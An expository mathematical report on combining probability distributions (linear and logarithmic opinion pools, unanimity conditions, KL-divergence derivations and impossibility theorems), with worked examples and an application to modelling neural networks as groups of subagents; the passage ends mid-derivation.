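# Unanimity in the pooling of probability distributions, and its use in modelling neural networks as groups of subagents

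## Probability distributions as beliefs and as preferences, and two ways to combine them

Opinion pooling is the study of how to combine several probability distributions into one. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) give the example of three climate experts who put the chance of a certain rise in temperature at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and whose panel has to report a single figure. Juries face a similar problem, as does a statistician who wants one prior distribution from several colleagues. Dietrich and List also describe a single person who must reconcile the opinions of different "selves" about the safety of mountaineering before deciding on a hike. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) note in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* that the distributions now come from sensors, models or data sets more often than from human experts. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024)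 write in *Opinion Pooling* that no one method suits every occasion, and much of the literature is therefore about which conditions a method should meet.

A pooling rule is a function that takes the distributions of n members, P_1 to P_n, and returns one distribution P over the same outcomes. When the members agree, the rule should presumably preserve their agreement. Several unanimity conditions make this precise, because members can agree on a whole distribution, on the probability of a single event, or on which of two options is better. A more demanding condition requires every member to do at least as well under P as under its own distribution. This condition is central to *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026), which proposes treating a neural network as a group of subagents. For "doing well" to make sense there, a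 member's distribution has to express what the member wants as well as what it expects.

### One distribution, two readings

Suppose a canteen will serve exactly one dish tomorrow, either soup, pasta or curry. A probability distribution over these outcomes is a list of three non-negative numbers that sum to one. Member 1's distribution is P_1 = (0.64, 0.32, 0.04), in the order soup, pasta, curry, and member 2's is P_2 = (0.04, 0.32, 0.64). An event is a set of outcomes, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those outcomes. For member 1, "anything but soup" has probability 0.32 + 0.04 = 0.36.

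These numbers are usually read as beliefs. Member 1 thinks soup is likely and curry very unlikely, regardless of what it would like to eat. The numbers can also be read as preferences, in which case member 1 favours soup and would choose it 64% of the time if the choice were its own. Lee and colleagues take this second reading from active inference, a theory in which an agent predicts, and so favours, the outcomes it seeks to bring about. In their example, a hungry agent gives higher probability to outcomes in which it obtains food.

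A person can be 90% sure of a flood and dread it, so a distribution that describes someone's beliefs need not describe their preferences. Treating the two as the same is a modelling decision that no theorem requires. It is more natural when the distribution is over the agent's own actions. For example, a language model's distribution over the next token (a word or a piece of one) is a prediction of how the text continues, and it also determines how often the model writes each continuation.

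Softmax is the function that carries utilities over into probabilities. Given a utility U_i(x) for each outcome x, it exponentiates the utilities and divides by their total:

P_i(x) = exp U_i(x) / Σ_y exp U_i(y)

If member 1 has utilities of 2.77 for soup, 2.08 for pasta and 0 for curry, the exponentials are 16, 8 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 25, gives back (0.64, 0.32, 0.04). Conversely, taking the logarithm of P_i recovers U_i up to an additive constant. The constant doesn't affect the probabilities, because adding 10 to all three utilities multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

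In standard utility theory, doubling all of an agent's utilities doesn't change its choices. Under softmax, however, doubling member 1's utilities would change its distribution to roughly (0.80, 0.20, 0.003), which is much more lopsided. Softmax therefore fixes the unit of utility, and any sum of utilities across members is in that unit.

### The log score, entropy and KL divergence

The log score of a distribution is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. This report uses natural logarithms throughout, so P_1 scores −0.45 if the canteen serves soup, −1.14 for pasta and −3.22 for curry. The score is never positive, and scores closer to zero are better. Lee and colleagues use this score as a member's utility, U_i(x) = log P_i(x), and call it epistemic utility. They choose the logarithm because neural networks are normally trained to maximise the log-probability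 of the training data.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ_x P(x) log P(x)

The entropy of a distribution is the negative of its average log score when outcomes follow that distribution. For P_1, it is 0.64 × 0.446 + 0.32 × 1.139 + 0.04 × 3.219, or about 0.78. A distribution that is certain of one dish has entropy 0, and the uniform distribution over three dishes has the maximum, log 3, or about 1.10.

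The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution stands in for another:

KL(P || Q) = Σ_x P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

For KL(P_1 || P_2), soup contributes 0.64 × log 16, or 1.77. Pasta contributes nothing, since both members give it the same probability, and curry subtracts 0.11, for a total of 1.66. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The order of the distributions matters, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For example, KL(P_1 || uniform) is 0.32, while KL(uniform || P_1) is 0.50. The second figure is higher because the uniform distribution puts a third of its weight on curry, to which P_1 gives very little probability.

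If outcomes follow P, the expected log score of Q is −H(P) − KL(P || Q). Member 1 therefore expects a score of −0.78 from its own distribution and −2.44 from member 2's, and the difference, 1.66, is the KL divergence. Since this divergence is never negative, member 1 cannot expect any other distribution to score higher than its own, so a forecaster paid by the log score maximizes its expected payment by reporting honestly.

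### The linear pool and the log pool

Both pools use weights b_1 to b_n, non-negative numbers that sum to one and set each member's influence. The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the members' probabilities:

P(x) = Σ_i b_i P_i(x)

The log pool is their weighted geometric average, which needs a further division so that the result sums to one:

P(x) = (1/Z) Π_i P_i(x)^(b_i), where Z = Σ_y Π_i P_i(y)^(b_i)

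With equal weights, the linear pool of the two canteen members gives soup (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34. The geometric average for soup is the square root of 0.64 × 0.04, or 0.16. It is 0.32 for pasta and 0.16 for curry, so the three averages sum to Z = 0.64. Dividing each by Z gives the last row below.

| | Soup | Pasta | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Member 2 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
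| Linear pool | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Log pool | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Pasta, which neither member minds, comes last in the linear pool and first in the log pool. The linear pool works like a lottery that draws a member according to the weights and then draws a dish from that member's distribution. Lee and colleagues liken it to a random dictatorship. A dish gets no extra probability in this lottery for being acceptable to both members. The log pool instead takes the geometric average of the members' ratios for every pair of outcomes. For pasta against soup, member 1's ratio is 1 to 2 and member 2's is 8 to 1, so the pool's ratio is 2 to 1.

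Dietrich and List trace the linear pool to Stone's 1961 work on groups that share a utility function but differ over probabilities, or even to Laplace. Genest and Zidek's *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986) surveys the theory of pooling and includes an annotated bibliography. According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, the linear pool remains the most common choice in practice, in fields such as meteorology, economics and medical diagnosis, and often outperforms more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit.

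The pools differ most sharply when a member gives an option zero probability. Suppose member 2 moves its last 0.04 from soup to pasta and now holds (0, 0.36, 0.64). In the linear pool, soup falls only from 0.34 to 0.32. In the log pool, soup falls from 0.25 to 0, because a product with a zero in it is zero, and the pool becomes roughly (0, 0.68, 0.32). Any member with a positive weight can veto an option this way, even if its weight is only 0.01.

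Whether the veto is desirable depends on whether the numbers represent preferences or beliefs. If they are preferences, every member has what Lee and colleagues describe as an absolute veto over outcomes it detests. If they are beliefs, a single overconfident member can commit the group to an error that no later evidence can correct, because updating on evidence never raises a probability of zero. The log pool is undefined if no outcome has positive probability under both of two members' distributions. Lee and colleagues avoid these cases by assuming that every member gives every outcome a positive probability. Softmax guarantees this because the exponential of a finite utility is never zero.

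A very small probability still has a strong effect on the log pool, though. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), two experts assign an outcome probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5, and the equally weighted log pool gives it about 0.03. The linear pool would give it 0.25.

### Each pool as the closest distribution to its members

Both formulas also follow from requiring the pool to be as close as possible to all the members at once. If KL divergence is the measure of closeness, the order of the two distributions in it determines which formula results.

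Put the candidate pool P first and minimise Σ_i b_i KL(P || P_i). Because the weights sum to one, the objective expands to

Σ_x P(x) log P(x) − Σ_x P(x) log Π_i P_i(x)^(b_i)

The product in the second term equals Z × G(x), where G is the log pool and Z is its normalising constant, so the objective becomes KL(P || G) − log Z. Z depends only on the members and weights, so P affects only the KL term. That term is zero when P = G and positive otherwise, so the log pool is the unique minimiser.

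Now put the members first and minimise Σ_i b_i KL(P_i || P). Lee and colleagues solve this with a Lagrange multiplier, but an identity that *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) recalls from the older literature gets there faster. Write A for the linear pool and split each logarithm, log(P_i/P), into log(P_i/A) + log(A/P). The weighted sum becomes

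Σ_i b_i KL(P_i || A) + KL(A || P)

The first term does not depend on P, and the second is zero only when P = A, so the linear pool is the unique minimiser this time.

The canteen example bears this out, with each pool ahead on its own criterion:

| | Average divergence, pool first | Average divergence, members first |
|---|---|---|
| Log pool | 0.4463 | 0.3855 |
| Linear pool | 0.5126 | 0.3192 |

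Using the wrong pool adds 0.0663 in both columns, because the extra term in both identities is KL(A || G), the divergence of the linear pool from the log pool.

The order of the arguments also explains the veto. KL(P || P_i) is infinite if P gives positive probability to an outcome that member i excludes, so a pool that minimises this divergence must exclude that outcome too. KL(P_i || P) is infinite if P excludes an outcome that member i allows, so the linear pool must allow every outcome that any member with positive weight allows.

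Lee and colleagues present these derivations as evidence that the pools are not arbitrary. The derivations do support this to an extent, but the resulting pool depends on which divergence is chosen. Koliander and colleagues prove that another measure, the Pearson χ² divergence, leads to a weighted harmonic average, and that squared distance leads to the arithmetic one again. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) concludes that someone with a reason to favour one divergence can use such results to argue for a pool, or vice versa.

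### Averaging utilities

The preference reading supplies a reason of its own for the log pool. Let the group's utility be the weighted average of its members' utilities:

U(x) = Σ_i b_i log P_i(x)

A weighted sum is the standard aggregate in welfare economics, and Lee and colleagues adopt it for that reason. Exponentiating U(x) gives the product Π_i P_i(x)^(b_i), and dividing by the total gives the log pool. In the canteen, member 1's utilities are (2.77, 2.08, 0) and member 2's are (0, 2.08, 2.77). Their average is (1.39, 2.08, 1.39), with exponentials 4, 8 and 4, and dividing by 16 gives (0.25, 0.50, 0.25). The constants that softmax leaves undetermined do not change the result here either, since they shift the group's utility equally for every dish.

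Welfare economics supports the averaging but not the softmax that follows. A group that maximised its average utility would serve pasta every day, for an average log score of −1.14. Under the log pool, pasta is served half the time and the average is −1.49. The log pool instead maximises the sum of the average log score and the pool's entropy, which is the first objective above with its signs reversed. This sum is −1.14 for certain pasta, which has no entropy, and −0.45 for the log pool, which has entropy 1.04. The log pool is thus a compromise between giving the members what they favour and keeping the outcome spread out, and its definition does not guarantee that any particular member benefits.

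## What unanimity requires, and which versions the log pool meets

The log pool preserves only some kinds of agreement, and a group should sometimes depart from what its members agree on. Pennock and Wellman (1999), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, list the preservation of agreement as one of two "seemingly incontrovertible" assumptions about pooling. The other is that there is no dictator, a member whose distribution the pooling rule always returns.

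### Four kinds of agreement

Unanimity preservation, the version Pennock and Wellman have in mind, requires that if all members hold the same distribution, the pool is that distribution. Elkin and Pettigrew call this the global version and contrast it with a local one, event-wise unanimity, which requires that if all members give an event the same probability, the pool does too, even if they disagree about other events. The local version is stronger, since members who hold the same distribution agree about every event.

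Zero preservation requires the pool to give an event probability zero whenever every member does. This follows from event-wise unanimity, with zero as the shared probability, but Dietrich and List note that it is logically independent of unanimity preservation. For example, a rule preserves unanimity if it returns the members' distribution when they all hold the same one and the uniform distribution otherwise. But if two canteen members rule out curry and differ over soup and pasta, this rule gives curry probability 1/3. A rule that multiplies the members' probabilities, without taking a root, and then rescales them keeps every shared zero but changes almost every distribution that the members share.

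The log pool preserves zeros whenever it is defined, because a zero from any one member makes the pooled probability zero. Koliander and colleagues don't apply this condition to the log pool, since they define that pool only for members who assign no zeros.

Unanimity about expectations is the most demanding of the four. Let f(x) assign a number to each outcome, such as the canteen's profit on each dish. For any such f and any number c, if every member's expected value of f is at least c, the pool's must be too. Event-wise unanimity is a special case. If f is 1 for the outcomes in an event and 0 for the rest, its expected value is the event's probability. Applying the condition to both f and −f then keeps the pool's probability for the event between the lowest and the highest of the members' probabilities, which Elkin and Pettigrew call boundedness. If the members all give the event the same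 probability, the pool must therefore give it that probability too.

| If every member... | then the pool... | Linear pool | Log pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds the same distribution | is that distribution | always | always |
| gives an event probability zero | gives it zero | always | always, where defined |
| gives an event the same probability | gives it that probability | always | guaranteed only with two outcomes |
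| puts an expected value at c or more | does so too | always | guaranteed only with two outcomes |

Lee and colleagues use "unanimous" differently, to mean that every member of the group gains from the pooling. Theorems about beliefs also vary in the unanimity condition they assume. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* gives three versions of each of its two main results, which differ in this condition.

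### Members who hold the same distribution

The proof that the log pool preserves unanimity takes two lines. If every member holds P, the product in the formula is

Π_i P(x)^(b_i) = P(x)^(Σ_i b_i) = P(x)

because the weights sum to one. These values already sum to one, so Z = 1 and the pool is P.

The argument fails if the weights don't sum to one. Suppose two members both hold (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and each has weight 1 instead of 1/2. The products are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which sum to 0.46, so the pooled distribution is about (0.783, 0.196, 0.022). The group is now more confident in the first outcome than either member. With ten such members, the first outcome would get 0.999. Weights that sum to less than one have the opposite effect. If the two members had weight 1/4 each, the result would be roughly (0.47, 0.33, 0.19), which is flatter than the distribution they share.

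If everyone shares the distribution P and the weights sum to s, the pooled distribution is P^s, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. Rescaling can restore P only if P^(s−1) is the same for every outcome with positive probability. When s differs from 1, this requires P to be uniform over those outcomes. So, as Elkin and Pettigrew conclude, the only multiplicative rules that preserve unanimity for every shared distribution are those whose weights sum to one.

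The sum of the weights also matters under the preference reading. Raising P to the power s multiplies every log-probability by s, so giving each member a weight of 1 adds their utilities instead of averaging them. In welfare economics, a sum and an average rank the options identically, so either will do. After a softmax, however, they give different distributions, and only the average gives two identical members the distribution they share.

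Unanimity preservation is a weak test. Koliander and colleagues consider the Hölder pools, a family that raises each member's probability to a power α, takes the weighted average, raises the result to the power 1/α and rescales. The linear pool has α = 1, the harmonic pool has α = −1, and the log pool is the limit as α approaches 0. Every pool in the family returns a distribution unchanged when all members share it, because an average of equal numbers is that number. The condition therefore gives no reason to choose the log pool over the linear one. It also doesn't apply when members' probabilities differ even slightly, such as in the third decimal place.

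### Members who agree about a single event

Two members with equal weights might hold (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), so that they agree on the first outcome. The geometric averages are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which sum to 0.9, and dividing by 0.9 gives a log pool of about (0.556, 0.222, 0.222). The linear pool is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which keeps the agreed 0.5. The log pool also raised an agreed probability in the canteen example, where both members gave pasta 0.32 and the pooled probability was 0.50.

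The cause is the members' disagreement about the other two outcomes. The geometric average of 0.4 and 0.1 is 0.2, while their arithmetic average is 0.25, so each of those outcomes loses 0.05 and the first loses nothing. Rescaling then divides the missing 0.1 among all three outcomes in proportion to their geometric averages.

A formula covers the general case. Suppose all members give an event A the probability a. Within A they may still disagree about which outcome is likelier, so let P_i(x | A) be member i's probability for x given that A occurs, and define

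Z_A = Σ_(x in A) Π_i P_i(x | A)^(b_i)

A weighted geometric average never exceeds the arithmetic one, so Z_A is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the members agree on every detail inside A. Define Z_B in the same way for the outcomes outside A. The log pool's probability for A is then

a Z_A / [a Z_A + (1 − a) Z_B]

The pool keeps the agreed figure a only when Z_A = Z_B. Otherwise it raises the probability of whichever side the members disagree about less. In the example, Z_A is 1 because the event contains a single outcome. The members' conditional distributions outside the event are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), so Z_B is 0.8 and the pooled probability of the event is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.556.

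The shift can be very large. If two members hold (0.1, 0.899, 0.001) and (0.1, 0.001, 0.899), both think the first outcome is improbable, but the log pool gives it a probability of about 0.63. More extreme disagreement about the other two outcomes would bring that probability arbitrarily close to 1. This has some appeal as a compromise between preferences, since each member strongly dislikes one of the other outcomes. But it is an odd forecast, at least if the members share their evidence, because the group would treat an outcome as probable when every member thinks it is improbable.

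The log pool also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two forecasters both give a dry day probability 1/2. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other reverses these figures. Over the three outcomes, the equally weighted log pool gives a dry day a probability of about 0.515. If heavy and light rain count as a single outcome, both forecasters give rain 1/2, and the log pool gives a dry day exactly 0.5. The linear pool gives 0.5 either way. Anyone who uses a log pool therefore has to say which outcomes are the basic ones. For a language model, Lee and colleagues suggest the tokens in its vocabulary, but a tokenizer that divided the same text differently could lead to a different pool.

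The log pool also handles another kind of partial agreement better than the linear pool. Suppose two members agree that two events are independent but disagree about how likely they are. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, one member gives both events a probability of 0.5 and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.6. The linear pool gives the events 0.65 and 0.55 and puts the chance that both occur at 0.365. Independence would require 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.3575, so the pool contains a correlation that neither member believes in. The log pool gives the events 0.667 and 0.551, and the chance of both is their product, 0.367. The log pool preserves independence here because it multiplies powers of the members' distributions, and if each distribution is a product of two factors, one for each event, the result is too. But when a third event depends on both of the others, the log pool will in general make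 the original two dependent.

### Members who agree about an expected value

Unanimity about expectations holds for every f and c exactly when the pool lies in the convex hull of the members. This hull is the set of all their weighted averages, Σ_i w_i P_i, where the w_i are non-negative and sum to one. With three outcomes, one can draw each distribution as a point in a triangle. The hull of two members is then the line segment between their points, and the hull of three is usually a smaller triangle.

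Suppose first that the pool lies in the hull, so P = Σ_i w_i P_i. The expected value of f under P is then the average of the members' expected values with the same weights, so if each member's expected value is at least c, the pool's is too.

For the converse, suppose that P lies outside the hull. The hull is closed and convex, so the separating-hyperplane theorem applies: some flat boundary (a straight line, in the triangle) has the whole hull on one side and P strictly on the other. In symbols, there are numbers f(x) and c such that

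Σ_x f(x) Q(x) ≥ c for every Q in the hull, while Σ_x f(x) P(x) < c

These sums are expected values of f. Every member belongs to the hull, so the expected value of f is at least c under every member. It is below c under the pool, so the condition fails.

In the example with 0.5 and 0.556, every point on the segment between the members gives the first outcome probability 0.5, so the log pool, which gives it 0.556, is not on the segment. A suitable f is a ticket that pays £1 if the first outcome does not occur. Both members value the ticket at 50p, but it is worth about 44p under the log pool. A group that used the log pool to set prices would sell the ticket for 45p, and both members would expect to lose 5p on the sale.

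Boundedness doesn't rule out every such case. For example, if two members have distributions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the pool is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the pool's probability for every outcome and combination of outcomes lies within the members' range. But a ticket that pays £1, £2 and nothing on the three outcomes has an expected value of £1.20 under both members' distributions and £1.00 under the pool. The pool has to lie in the hull to rule out all such cases.

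With only two outcomes, the log pool always lies in the hull of the members' distributions, because its odds are the weighted geometric average of the members' odds, which falls between the lowest and the highest. With more outcomes and two members, it hardly ever does. The hull is then the segment between P_1 and P_2. If r(x) is the ratio P_1(x)/P_2(x), a distribution on the segment satisfies P(x)/P_2(x) = w r(x) + (1 − w), which is a straight line in r. The log pool satisfies P(x)/P_2(x) = r(x)^(b_1)/Z, which is a curve that bends downwards throughout if b_1 is between 0 and 1. A line meets such a curve at most twice, so the log pool of two different members can lie on the segment only if r takes just two values. In that case, the members differ only on how likely one event is, and agree on all probabilities conditional on whether it happens. The canteen members' ratios take three values,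 16, 1 and 1/16, so their log pool lies outside the hull.

A larger group leaves more room for the log pool to be a weighted average of its members. For example, if three members hold (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), their equally weighted log pool and their plain average are both the uniform distribution. Small changes to any of the three would leave the pool inside the triangle they form. The log pool can therefore respect expectations for a particular group, but it is not guaranteed to.

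The linear pool does offer one, since it lies in the hull by definition, but other rules do too. The weights w_i in the proof may change from one group of members to the next, while a linear pool must use the same weights every time. A further condition, event-wise independence, is needed to keep the weights fixed.

### Whether agreement should survive pooling

Suppose two experts both put the chance of a flood at 0.6, one after studying river levels and the other after studying the state of the dams. If both started with a probability below 0.6, someone with both sets of evidence would have more reason to expect a flood than either expert has, so a pool that stayed at 0.6 would leave half of the evidence unused.

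To see what the group should conclude, let p be a prior distribution that the members shared before they collected anything. Let L_i(x) be the likelihood of member i's evidence, that is, the probability of finding it if x is the true outcome. By Bayes's rule, P_i(x) is proportional to p(x) L_i(x). If the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, a person who had all of them would hold a distribution proportional to p(x) Π_i L_i(x). Substituting P_i(x)/p(x) for each likelihood gives

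P(x) ∝ p(x)^(1−n) Π_i P_i(x)

Dietrich and List call this multiplicative pooling, and Koliander and colleagues identify it as the correct rule for observations that are independent in this sense. With a uniform prior, it reduces to the product with weights of 1, which earlier turned (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into (0.783, 0.196, 0.022). That increase in confidence is correct if the two members had separate evidence and started from a uniform prior.

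The answer depends heavily on the prior, as the two flood experts show:

| Shared prior for a flood | Pool when both experts say 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 |

The group should go above 0.6 only if the experts started below it. If they started at 0.8, each has found a reason to doubt the flood, and together they have two. Dietrich and List specify a much lower prior in their own example, where a panel of climate experts all reach 0.9. For three such experts and a prior of 0.5, the formula gives about 0.999.

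Multiplicative pooling preserves unanimity for exactly one distribution, the prior p. If all n members hold P, the pool is proportional to P × (P/p)^(n−1), so it equals P only if P = p. In that case, no member has learned anything that would change the group's distribution.

Dietrich and List also derive the rule from a condition they call individualwise Bayesianity, which says that the pool should be the same whether one member learns something before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. They prove that only multiplicative pools satisfy this condition. It is incompatible with unanimity preservation. Suppose n members all hold P, and each separately receives evidence with the same likelihood L. They all update to P × L, rescaled, so unanimity preservation requires the pool to be that distribution. Individualwise Bayesianity instead requires P × L^n, rescaled, because the evidence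 is counted once for each member.

Statisticians rely on this kind of accumulation when a data set is too large for one machine. Koliander and colleagues describe methods that split the data, compute a distribution from each part and multiply the results. If the prior is flat and two halves of a data set give the same bell curve, the whole data set should give a curve with half the variance. A log pool with weights that sum to one would instead return the same curve that each half gave.

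Private evidence provides an even clearer argument against event-wise unanimity. Suppose exactly one of three equally likely suspects is guilty. One detective has proof that clears Carol, and so assigns probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) to Alice, Bob and Carol. Another has proof that clears Bob, and assigns (0.5, 0, 0.5). Both give Alice 0.5, but their combined evidence shows that she is guilty. The linear pool keeps her at 0.5, while the log pool correctly puts her at 1. The log pool gets this right because it is sensitive to disagreement about other outcomes, the same property that seemed odd in the earlier forecast.

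Boundedness faces a similar objection. Elkin and Pettigrew report that *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran and colleagues, 2016) argues from a case of Christensen's in which a doctor is 97% confident about the right dose of a drug, then learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident of it. Averaging would lower her confidence slightly, but Christensen thinks the news should raise it. Multiplying the two doctors' odds, from an even prior, would take her to about 99.9%, which seems too high if both learned the dose from the same textbook.

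Dietrich and List defend unanimity preservation for the case where all members have the same information. Members can then differ only in how they interpret it, and if they also interpret it alike, the group has nothing further to learn from their agreement. Multiplying their probabilities would count the same evidence once per member. Ten colleagues who started from an even prior, read the same report and each arrived at 0.6 would end up at 0.98. Group discussion tends to move members towards this case, because they share what they know before pooling.

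Most real groups fall in between, and a natural compromise is to average first and then move the average further from the prior. The generalized multiplicative pool of Koliander and colleagues allows this. Its weights b_i can have any sum s, and it includes the prior with exponent 1 − s. When s is 1, the prior drops out and the log pool remains. When every weight is 1, s equals n and the result is full multiplicative pooling. For the flood experts, with an even prior and equal weights, s = 1 gives 0.60, s = 1.5 gives 0.65 and s = 2 gives 0.69. The sum s is only a rough estimate of how much separate evidence the group has, because according to Dietrich and List, information that only some members share requires a more complicated rule.

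The multiplicative rules also require more than the members' distributions. Someone has to know the prior, and the derivation fails if the members' evidence is correlated, even if no two of them have seen the same thing. If the members had different priors, Dietrich and List suggest merging those with an equally weighted log pool, because they take priors to rest only on shared background. The log pool, which preserves unanimity, is thus used to combine opinions based on what the members have in common, while multiplication adds what each has learned alone. A more radical approach treats the members' distributions as data for an outside observer, who updates on them by Bayes's rule. An observer who knows that all the experts tend to exaggerate would then lower their shared probability of 0.9. This requires a full model of how experts form the opinions they report, and Dietrich and List doubt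 that a group could find one and agree on it.

None of this gives a group a reason to override preferences its members share. If two members would each choose soup 60% of the time, neither has evidence about soup that the other lacks, and serving it 78% of the time would not suit either of them better. The subagents of Lee and colleagues are harder to classify, because their distributions represent predictions as well as preferences. But they all respond to the same preceding text, so they are more like the colleagues with one report than the flood experts, and weights that sum to one fit that case.

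## Why no pooling rule has every desirable property

The linear pool preserves all four kinds of agreement, but its result can depend on whether the members learn new evidence before or after they pool. The log pool gives the same result either way. A series of theorems, most of them from the 1980s, shows that only a rule that copies a single member can satisfy both the condition behind the linear pool and the condition behind the log pool.

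### From event-wise independence to the linear pool

Event-wise independence requires the pool's probability for an event to depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. In the canteen, the group's figure for soup may depend on each member's figure for soup, but not on how the members divide the rest between pasta and curry. Taking the median for each dish meets this condition, but the medians may not sum to 1. If three members hold (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the median for every dish is 0.1, and the medians sum to 0.3. Rescaling them to sum to 1 would break the condition, because the figure for soup would then depend on the medians for the other two dishes.

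With three or more outcomes, the only rules that accept every combination of distributions and satisfy both event-wise independence and unanimity preservation are linear pools with fixed weights. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* credits this theorem to a 1980 paper by Aczél and Wagner.

To see why it holds, let h_A(s_1, ..., s_n) be the pool's probability for event A when member i gives A the probability s_i. If all members share a distribution that gives A probability zero, unanimity preservation requires the pool to give A zero too, so h_A(0, ..., 0) = 0. Now suppose every member rules out pasta. The pool then rules it out too, so "soup" and "soup or pasta" have the same probability for each member and in the pool, which means the two events have the same function. If the members rule out soup instead, the same argument shows that "pasta" and "soup or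 pasta" have the same function. Repeating this with the other pairs shows that a single function h serves for every event.

Next, let member i give soup s_i and pasta t_i, with the remainder going to curry. The pool's probability for "soup or pasta" must be the sum of its probabilities for the two dishes, so

h(s_1 + t_1, ..., s_n + t_n) = h(s_1, ..., s_n) + h(t_1, ..., t_n)

This is Cauchy's functional equation, so h is a sum of n functions g_i, one for each member, each satisfying g_i(s + t) = g_i(s) + g_i(t). It follows that g_i(s) = s g_i(1) for every fraction s between 0 and 1. Since probabilities are never negative, g_i cannot fall as s rises, so the same equation holds for the numbers between the fractions. If b_i = g_i(1), the pool's probability for the event is therefore Σ_i b_i s_i. The b_i sum to one because a group whose members are all certain of soup must be certain of it too.

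The impossibility result depends on the third outcome. With only soup and pasta, each member's probability for soup determines their probability for pasta, and the only constraint is that the two pooled probabilities sum to one. Many rules satisfy this constraint, including the log pool.

In 1981 McConway derived the linear pool from the marginalisation property, which requires the group to get the same result whether it merges some outcomes before pooling or afterwards. Koliander and colleagues note that this is equivalent to event-wise independence. If the members merge everything into "soup" and "not soup" before they pool, the pooled probability of soup can depend only on their probabilities for soup. The log pool lacks this property, as the example of the dry day showed.

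Without unanimity preservation, a few more rules qualify. One can mix a fixed distribution into the linear pool, as a chair might do by always giving some weight to their own view. With finitely many outcomes, weights can also be negative. For example, a rule could give each of three dishes the probability (1 − P_1(x))/2, so that the group finds a dish less probable the more probable member 1 finds it. These probabilities are never negative and sum to one, and the pool's probability for any event depends only on that event and member 1's probability for it. Koliander and colleagues point out that negative weights are impossible for continuous distributions. A density has no upper limit, so subtracting a multiple of a member's density would sometimes give a negative result.

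### Groups that consider only some propositions

The proof assumes that each member assigns a probability to every event. Ivanovska and Slavkovik (2019), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments*, object that this is often unrealistic. In their example, someone choosing a hotel collects ratings from six websites, none of which reports whether the hotel is good value. Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* extends the theorem to groups that consider only a limited list of propositions, called an agenda. The agenda contains the negation of each proposition on it.

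Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus in Motion*, restate the result in terms of logical formulas. In their version, a pooling rule must be linear if it satisfies event-wise independence for the propositions on the agenda and is consensus compatible. Consensus compatibility means that if every member's stated probabilities are consistent with some proposition having probability 1, the group's are too, even if the proposition is not on the agenda. The result requires the agenda to contain more than four propositions that are neither necessarily true nor necessarily false, and not to be nested. An agenda is nested if, apart from negations, its propositions form a chain in which each implies the next.

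Nested agendas are exempt because none of their propositions must have a probability equal to the sum of others. Suppose a climate panel considers only whether temperatures will rise by at least one, two or three degrees. Its members might give these propositions probabilities of (0.9, 0.6, 0.1), (0.8, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.3). The medians are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, which are consistent because they fall as the threshold rises. The medians will be consistent whatever consistent probabilities the members give. If the panel adds "between one and two degrees", however, the probability of that proposition must equal the probability of at least one degree minus that of at least two, so the pooling rule must again satisfy the additive equation.

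### Learning before or after pooling

Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a machine has a fault. The first assigns probabilities (0.8, 0.2) to fault and no fault, and the second assigns (0.2, 0.8). An alarm then sounds. It always sounds if there is a fault and sounds a quarter of the time if there is not, so the likelihoods are (1, 0.25). The first engineer's probability for a fault rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05), or about 0.94. The second engineer's rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5.

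With equal weights, both pools gave a fault 0.5 before the alarm, and updating that figure gives 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. If the engineers update first, the results differ:

| Probability of a fault | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Log pool | 0.80 | 0.80 |

External Bayesianity is the requirement that the two orders always give the same result. According to *Conditionally Externally Bayesian Graphs*, Madansky proposed it in 1964 as a standard for group belief. To check that the log pool meets it, let L(x) be the likelihood of the evidence and let c_i = Σ_y P_i(y) L(y), the probability that member i gave to the evidence in advance. Member i's updated distribution is P_i(x) L(x)/c_i, and

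Π_i [P_i(x) L(x)/c_i]^(b_i) = L(x) Π_i P_i(x)^(b_i) / Π_i c_i^(b_i)

The last factor is the same for every outcome, so it cancels in rescaling and leaves the original log pool, updated once on L. This step requires the weights to sum to one. If each engineer had a weight of 1, updating before pooling would count the alarm twice and give a probability of 0.94.

The linear pool also has an exact formula. Updating it gives

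Σ_i [b_i c_i / Σ_j b_j c_j] P_i(x | evidence)

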